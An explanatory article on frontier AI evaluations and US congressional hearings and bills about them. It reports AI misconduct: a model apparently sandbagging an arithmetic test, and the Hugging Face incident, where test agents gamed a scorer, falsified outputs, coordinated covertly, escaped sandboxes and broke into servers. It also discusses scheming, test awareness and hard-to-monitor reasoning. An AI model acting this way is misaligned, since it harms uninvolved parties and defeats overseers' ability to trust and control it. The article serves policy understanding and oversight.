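# Evaluation and Oversight Proposals for Frontier AI in Legislative Debate

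## Frontier models, evaluations and how legislatures hear about them

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Developers began running these tests voluntarily on their own models. Since 2023, witnesses before the United States Congress and other legislatures have argued that the law should require such testing. Lawmakers have responded with drafts and bills that differ over who does the testing and what a government may do with the results.

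Political interest has risen, fallen and risen again. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an early period when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly called for licensing powerful models and governments met for an AI Safety Summit. The US federal government later turned against regulation and opposed states that tried it. Then in April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) saw the change of mood most clearly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

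### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability of its time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025, a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave five examples, each from a different company, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Newer models have since overtaken all five. A statute that listed models by name would be out of date within a year, so drafters look for a measurable proxy, such as the computing power a developer used in training or the size of the company.

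A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights. Programmers write the instructions that conventional software follows, whereas the developer of a frontier model writes a training procedure from which the model's skills emerge. In the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents and code. Later stages reward the model for answers that people prefer or for solving problems with checkable solutions. A model that has learned to read, write and debug code has much of what it needs to find flaws in a web browser, and may turn out to be good at it, even though nobody wrote a routine for that task.

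Developers can forecast a planned model's average prediction error fairly well, because that error falls along a smooth curve as computing power and data grow. They can't use the curve to predict which particular skills the model will have at a given error, so they have to train the model and then test it. Even then, what the model can do depends on how people use it. A model that fails a task in a chat window may succeed once someone connects it to a command line and lets it retry, so people can discover new abilities months after release.

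An unexpected capability is something a model turns out to be able or inclined to do that its developer did not intend or predict. The term covers both skills, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, and conduct, such as deceiving a tester. Evaluators examine the two separately because a model may have the skill to deceive and never use it.

Capabilities that developers did not intend can also be predictable. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the cyber abilities of the newest models followed a long trend and should have surprised nobody. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cited a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would climb from about 60% to 87% in roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around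 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole also listed real discoveries: an AI agent found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, Berkeley researchers used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google's agent found about 20 more that summer. The benchmark forecast is good evidence that general coding skill was predictable. The list of discoveries is weaker evidence, because the counts came from different teams with different methods and budgets. A legislator in 2025 could not have learned from either what a model scoring 93% could do to a hospital network.

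### An evaluation in four steps

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Cybersecurity is a convenient example because a computer can mark most of the answers.

1. Evaluators choose a danger and narrow it until they can test it. "Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague. "Finds and exploits a flaw in a networked system without human help" will do.

2. They build tasks that stand for the danger. CyBench, a widely used set, takes its tasks from security competitions. Each one hides a secret string of characters inside a vulnerable program or server, and the model succeeds by producing the string. A cyber range is more demanding: it simulates a whole network, through which the model must work its way over many steps.

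3. They run the model with tools. Software around the model lets it issue commands, read the output and try again, within a limit on how much text it may generate. The evaluators also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Safeguards on gives a picture of what an ordinary customer could get; safeguards off shows what a thief who stole the weights could get.

4. They compare the score with a threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers set these levels in safety frameworks, published documents that describe how they will handle severe risks. CSIS sees a consensus forming around rules that require such frameworks.

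Small choices in the third step can change the result substantially. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in ten. If the evaluators allow *k* independent attempts and count a single success as a pass, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.9^*k*, or about 65% for ten attempts. An attacker who can retry freely has a chance of success closer to 65% than to 10%. A reported score therefore means little without the number of attempts, the tools and the budget.

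Failure is also weaker evidence than success. A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to poor instructions or too little time rather than a lack of skill. The tasks also only approximate real attacks. A competition puzzle has a guaranteed solution and no defender watching, so a high score can overstate the danger to a well-guarded company.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos was the first model to complete every CyBench task, according to Meserole. A benchmark can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, so evaluators then need harder tests. Meserole reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range built by the British government's testers, so ranges may not stay hard for long either.

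The fourth step requires more judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. A safety framework usually describes a situation, such as a model giving a novice substantial help in making a weapon, whereas an evaluation produces a percentage. Someone has to decide whether that percentage means the model fits the description, and under voluntary arrangements that person works for the developer.

### Ability, behavior and help to people

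The cyber tests above measure ability, so the evaluators want the model to do its best and record how far it gets. Tests of behavior put the model in a situation where it could do something wrong and record what it does. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London organization that specializes in such tests, gave several models an arithmetic exam along with documents indicating that a high score would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% right, compared with 99% when the documents indicated that a good result would be rewarded, though nobody had told it to underperform. The setting was artificial, and the test did not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can get a low score on an ability test because it is holding back.

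Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, also weakens behavior tests, because the model may behave better than it would elsewhere. Ability tests are less affected because a model can't carry out a break-in without the necessary skill, though it can still fail on purpose.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps a person, which neither of the previous kinds of test does. Researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without the model, then compare the two groups. In an early trial, published by OpenAI in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Everyone had the internet, and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. A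 trial of that size can easily miss a modest effect, and answering questions in writing is very different from doing laboratory work. Trials also take time to recruit for and run, so the model is often out of date when the results appear.

### From a hearing to a law

Congress learns most of what it hears publicly about evaluations at committee hearings. The committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, calls the hearing and invites most of the witnesses. The minority party picks the others, often just one. Witnesses usually come voluntarily, although committees can subpoena them. Each witness submits a written statement beforehand, summarizes it in about five minutes, and then takes questions from members, who normally get five minutes each.

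A written statement is a better source than a spoken summary. Meserole's includes footnotes to the underlying test reports, which a spoken summary leaves out, and discloses that the Frontier Model Forum is industry-supported and has a policy against lobbying. For that reason, Meserole declined to recommend specific legislation but advised Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones.

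Committees may put witnesses under oath, and they do so more often in investigative hearings than in hearings on legislation. Lying under oath is perjury, and federal law also punishes knowingly false statements to a congressional investigation or review, sworn or unsworn. Neither rule applies to an honest forecast that turns out wrong, and much testimony about AI is forecasting. After the hearing, members can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing, sometimes weeks later. These answers tend to attract little attention, but they give witnesses room for technical detail that doesn't fit into five minutes of speaking.

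A hearing does not itself produce law. Members who want to legislate may first circulate a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before formal introduction. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this on June 4, 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal framework for AI. Obernolte's office invited comments from experts and the public in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The same day, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

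Seven weeks later the two members introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that "fast for Congress on anything". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with six sponsors, and records its referral on July 23 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

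In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, pressed for new language on containing models and for a September markup, a session at which committee members amend a bill and vote on advancing it. Kelley (2026) reported this in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, after a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

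A bill approved in committee is still far from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Party leaders control the floor schedule, so Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) were lobbying them that week for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Both chambers must pass identical text and the president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto. A bill that has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

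### Who takes part

- Frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the models. They send witnesses to hearings and hold most of the evidence.
- The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about threats and fund safety research.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *AI Framework FAQ* (2026) put its funding at $15 million, which the Great American AI Act would raise to $100 million a year. That draft would also give CAISI a basis in statute, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.
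- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, does similar work for the British government and built the cyber range that GPT-5.5 solved.
- METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can finish on their own.
- Apollo Research tests models for deception and related behavior.
- Campaign groups lobby for binding rules. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others wrote to the Senate asking for safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

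### The main US measures

Some of the bill names below refer to more than one text. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, carried in Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act first appeared as an outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Draft text followed two weeks later, announced in Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026).

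Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) gives the January start date of California's law. A separate federal bill would create an AI Safety Board. Only the two state measures had become law by early December 2026.

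| Measure | Sponsors | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Introduced September 29, 2025 | Create a mandatory evaluation program in the Energy Department |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Set a federal framework for AI and override some state laws for three years |
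| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | Summary, November 19, 2026 | Create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Lieu (D-CA), with bipartisan backing | July 2026 | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies |
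| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT), Beyer (D-VA) | Outline, November 19, 2026; discussion draft, December 2, 2026 | Place government evaluators inside developers and set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D-CA) | Announced December 3, 2026 | Require government approval before release of advanced models |
| SB 53 (California), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | State Sen. Wiener (D) | Signed September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | Make large developers disclose safety practices and catastrophic risks |
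| RAISE Act (New York) | Assemblymember Bores (D), State Sen. Gounardes (D) | Signed December 2025 | Require safety plans and incident reports from large developers |

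## Weighing testimony about unexpected capabilities

The case for every measure in that table depends on frontier models being dangerous enough, now or soon, to justify some legal duty on the companies that make them. Legislators can't test whether they are, so they ask witnesses. Most people who know the subject well enough to testify work for a developer, test models for a living or run a group that wants a particular law. They may still be right, but a listener needs to know what sort of claim each is making. Broadly, witnesses offer forecasts, results from developers' own tests, results from external evaluators, and accounts of incidents.

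### What each kind of claim can establish

A forecast shows what an informed person expects. It becomes evidence only later, when someone compares it with what happened, and that requires a date and an outcome people can agree on. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, former AI company insiders told the New York City Council on October 5, 2026 that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI. Nobody can check their estimate until it has a date. Witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was, so the council had no estimate from them to check.

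Self-interest can lead forecasters to overstate or understate what AI will be able to do. An executive who predicts enormous power for the next model is also advertising it, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford. They may play down the danger once the rules look expensive. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Independent forecasters have no product to sell, but their reputations and funding depend on people taking their predictions seriously.

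Developers know their own models best. They can test a model months before release, with its safeguards off and as much computing power as they like. A developer's report that its model did something alarming is good evidence that the model has at least that much ability. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, because the developer chose the tests, decided when to stop and decided what to publish. In December 2025 testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), Google described an internal team that constantly attacks the company's Gemini model, using automated methods, to expose weaknesses. The process is sensible, but a legislator would also want to know how many attacks still succeed. Alarming results can also have commercial value, since security teams will buy a model that finds software flaws.

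A legislature that has an external evaluator doesn't have to take the developer's word for a score. But evaluators usually get only a few days, a few versions of the model and whatever records the company hands over, which is less than the developer has. They also need the company to invite them back. Some sell the kind of testing they ask Congress to require, or seek grants for it.

An incident shows that a model can do something outside a test, but not how often it does so. Nobody outside the developer knows how many similar runs ended without incident, and some incidents never become public. The developer usually holds the logs and has a legal reason to be careful about sharing them. The security firms that comment on incidents have a financial interest too, since they sell protection against future ones.

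### A 2023 forecast about biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified on July 25, 2023 to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists two other witnesses, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects quotations about extreme risks. Its compiler had expected to find a handful and was surprised by how many there were.

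In a written statement, Amodei described Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, incompletely and unreliably. He then extrapolated to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years, and saw "a substantial risk" that they would be able "to fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put safeguards in place. Many more people might then have the means to carry out a large-scale attack.

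This forecast is better than most made to Congress because it gives a reason and a window, July 2025 to July 2026. But it refers only to a "substantial risk" and gives no probability, and because of its condition about safeguards, the absence of an attack proves little either way. Anthropic also withheld the details of the study, which might have helped an attacker, so senators had to trust Anthropic about the forecast's starting point.

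The closest thing to a test took place just as the window opened. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to leading AI models and left the rest with only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it (five people).

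The difference was not statistically significant, but so few participants finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those gaps was statistically significant either. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both AI making success less likely and AI helping enough to be a serious concern.

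Anthropic's classifications are more worrying than the trial. The company's safety framework sets a lower threshold for models that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help with novel weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company was treating a model as having reached that threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

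The developer ran these tests and judged the results itself. A company can treat a model as past a threshold as a precaution, without having measured anyone making a weapon. Anthropic has reasons both for and against this classification. It requires the company to run safeguards that cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists, but it also makes the chief executive's prediction look accurate.

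The forecast looks early, at least for novices. Models from the start of Amodei's window made no measurable difference to whether beginners could finish the laboratory work. It is not yet known whether models from the end of the window would make a difference, because the trial used mid-2025 models and their successors are much stronger. People who already have some training are a separate case, and OpenAI's small trial of January 2024 did not settle it. A larger version of the laboratory trial, with current models and both groups, would resolve more of this uncertainty than further testimony.

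Some members of Congress already speak as if the question were settled. Rep. Andy Ogles (R-Tenn.), opening a House hearing in June 2026, said that frontier models without the right safeguards can help with the hardest steps of building a biological weapon (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Four months after Hong and colleagues published their results, Ogles was presenting as fact what Amodei had called a substantial risk for the future.

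### Cyber claims before the House, June 2026

Ogles's June 4 hearing was mostly about cybersecurity, where claims are easier to check because an exploit either works or doesn't. At the hearing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum described the new models' cyber abilities as in line with the existing trend.

Anthropic itself reported two of the test results behind that argument: Mythos's perfect CyBench score, which Meserole took from the company's system card, and the 93% on SWE-bench Verified. The solved cyber range is an external result from UK AISI. The trend itself rests on a forecast by four researchers, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who appeared before the Senate in September with a much darker message.

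The same numbers can be read as a jump. The forecast implied that models would fail 13% of the tasks by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year failed about 20%, and Mythos, in April, failed 7%. The forecast holds up well over the whole period, but the share of failures fell by almost two thirds in those few months. Meserole's reading suits an organization whose members would rather strengthen existing channels than deal with a new agency, though the testimony did not play down the danger. Meserole told the House that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of cyberattacks, and that relatively unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI.

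Meserole also warned about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model gains much of the stronger model's ability but none of its safeguards. If this happens at scale, testing an American developer's model with its safeguards on will reveal only part of the capabilities available to attackers.

Google's witness, Sandra Joyce, runs its threat intelligence group, whose investigators had caught criminals using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google worked with the vendor to fix the flaw first. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), Joyce called this the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had seen. She inferred that governments were doing similar research and expected that other AI-developed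 zero-days were already in use. Few witnesses separate what they have confirmed so clearly from what they infer or expect. Google sells security products, including the AI defenses that the testimony recommends, which is a reason to give the confirmed case more weight than the expectation.

Joyce also said that attackers have used less sophisticated models to find flaws, by wrapping the models in software built for the purpose. A rule based only on the most powerful models would miss these cases.

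Jack Cable, who heads the code-security company Corridor, told the same hearing that the new models "aren't just hype". As evidence, according to Hendrix's transcript, he said that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found through Mythos and that software maintainers had fixed 6% of them. That figure shows a backlog but not how serious the flaws were, because maintainers may have put minor ones aside. Cable also said that attackers still mostly exploit the same types of flaw as ever, and that some of the flaws Mythos finds belong to a class first described in 1972. In his account, the change is in speed and scale.

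### The "Rogue AI" hearing and the Hugging Face incident

On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), links to the written statements. Five witnesses took the oath: Chris Painter, president of METR; Hobbhahn; Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit.

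OpenAI, which has most of the evidence, sent no witness. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Private meetings do not produce sworn answers or a public transcript.

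The main subject was a July incident in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed were sealed-off environments. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reported Painter's explanation that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and then hide that they had, and that the break-in was an "offshoot" of that effort.

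#### Checking the figures

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had investigated the incident in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave the same numbers as Painter for the message board, the messages and the attack. But they put the number of agents launched at "tens of thousands", as did Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The difference affects estimates of how common such behavior is. About one in eight agents joined the board if OpenAI launched 10,000, but one in 25 did if it launched 30,000.

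Painter's remark about concealment also needs a qualification. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained output that agents had deliberately falsified, but every case the investigators saw was an easily spotted trial run. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A senator who heard that they spent days hiding their tracks could easily have imagined something closer to a conspiracy against the agents' supervisors.

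In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the investigators' account, OpenAI confirmed that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that it had never meant to release, and delayed some training of its most advanced models.

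OpenAI's account helps explain the agents' behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject it. The scorer made no check that would have rejected it, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

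OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on July 21 the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

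The two reports agree, but they are less independent than they look. OpenAI supplied the records that the outside team analyzed and drew on that team's findings for its own report. Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about their limits. They had six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the team wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators had affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

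Little is known about matters outside the agreed scope. The outside investigators did not examine similar behavior during training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of the company's safeguards. In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, Sen. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every such incident and whether the company had withheld information from the investigators. He also referred to nearly 20,000 covert messages that agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. At the hearing, Painter called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

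#### Scheming and unreadable reasoning

Hobbhahn testified about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. Apollo's December 2024 experiment produced an example in an artificial setting, where a model deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. Hobbhahn told senators that abilities were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) supports this by citing a task in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The improvement is striking, but it concerns one narrow task, and comparable figures for progress in monitoring are much harder to find.

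One exchange concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out while they work, which people can read to see what a model is doing. Sen. Ruben Gallego (D-Ariz.) asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form that humans couldn't interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Liu reported that this was based on an OpenAI model researchers had seen the year before, whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable remedy and said that training other models to translate seemed "very brittle".

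The Hugging Face investigation is a useful check on that answer. The investigators worked out why agents had joined the attack largely by reading their chains of thought, even though these were clipped, full of private shorthand, and in places unclear to the team. So chains of thought were getting harder to read in 2026, but they were still partly legible.

Hobbhahn asked Congress to require developers to give independent evaluators employee-level access throughout development and to keep their models' reasoning readable. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, and its website promotes a monitoring product, Watcher, on the same page as Hobbhahn's account of the hearing. Senators are entitled to ask about this commercial interest, but it doesn't affect whether a particular model's reasoning is readable, which other researchers can check.

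#### A 50% estimate

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo said that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, and that they are starting to train it to do the rest. Once research was automated, people would be like a board of directors over a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. Groups of agents could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo also said that models were learning to recognize tests and becoming harder to monitor.

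Kokotajlo's forecast has a clear date, but its 50% probability is harder to use. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the outcome in 2028 will be almost no help in judging whether he was right. Senators could have asked for predictions that would come due sooner, such as the share of research projects that a company's models will complete without human help by the end of 2027. They could also have asked what would count as automating "the whole process", because companies and critics are likely to disagree about that.

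Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly over a loss of confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and wants the government to intervene. The testimony recommended much more disclosure and reducing the share of computing power used for automated research to something like 10%, from about half at OpenAI and Anthropic by recent estimates. Kokotajlo also complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days. Wijk and colleagues confirm both facts but add that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they asked, which makes the company seem rather more cooperative than Kokotajlo suggested.

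#### Known attacks, carried out faster

Gaudette, who gave the least dramatic testimony, said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial control systems, not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the physical equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

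A legislator could take this as reassurance, since an old precaution had worked. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to watch their networks properly. Dragos sells industrial security, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. But Meserole, who had no security product to sell, had given the House the same warning in June. Gaudette wanted Congress to update the law on sharing information about cyber threats and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack.

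#### The senators and China

Ohm discussed how to hold developers liable for what their agents do, and Hawley promised a bill on the subject. Most other Republicans on the panel were more concerned with China. Sen. Rick Scott of Florida warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and said the United States had to stay competitive. Sen. Joni Ernst of Iowa said China would not pause if America did. The division was not strictly partisan, as Sen. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for much the same reason.

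Gallego thought the premise was weak, asking why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate freely in its tightly controlled economy. Nobody at the hearing could answer with authority, because none of the five witnesses specialized in China. Gallego's argument also addresses only part of the worry, since a government might strictly control agents at home and still push its companies to build stronger ones.

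LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo suggested slowing the American companies would slow China's as well. Distillation is one way this could happen, since a company that learns from American models has less to copy if those models improve more slowly. The argument depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, and no one at the hearing gave a figure for that.

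Democrats mostly pressed for mandatory standards and reviews. Sen. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough and worried that policymakers couldn't know how many incidents had gone unreported. Sen. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also asked about incident reporting, so the parties may agree more on getting information than on what to do with it.

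### The skeptics

On March 3, 2026, the Senate Commerce subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". The subcommittee's chair, Ted Budd (R-N.C.), had assembled a panel to discuss practical uses of AI. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) names four witnesses: executives from a medical AI company, a robotics company and Siemens, and a researcher from the Brookings Institution. The Siemens witness said industrial AI had cut machine downtime by half and asked Congress to treat it differently from consumer AI.

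The hearing was a fair reminder that most AI in use has nothing to do with cyberattacks or viruses, and that a broadly drafted law could burden it. It did little to test the claims about frontier models, because nobody on the panel built or evaluated such models. The witnesses' figures came from companies describing their products, so a skeptic should treat them as cautiously as a warning from Anthropic. The timing was also unlucky, because Anthropic announced Mythos the next month.

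Earlier skeptical testimony came from Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Omaar's briefing to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023 included a section headed "Fears about God-like AI". Skeptics had a reasonable case then, because nearly all the frightening claims were forecasts and the companies making them stood to gain from seeming powerful. More than two years later, the results of Hong and colleagues gave that case some support in biology.

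Accusations of salesmanship continued even after the Hugging Face incident. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security expert, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", as quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. That may be a fair description of the press release, but it doesn't explain the event itself, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to take over its own research cluster. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist complained that few people seemed ready to face what the incident implied. The columnist discloses that a fiancé works at Anthropic, so checking for conflicts of interest shouldn't be left to critics of hype.

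A better objection is that the incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, set some tasks that may have been impossible, and let the agents work on them for an extraordinarily long time. Ordinary customers don't do these things, so the incident is poor evidence of how a released product will behave at a bank. It is much better evidence of what happens inside a developer, where people do run this sort of test, and it harmed a company that had no part in the experiment. A UK AISI test in the same month also affected a real software project.

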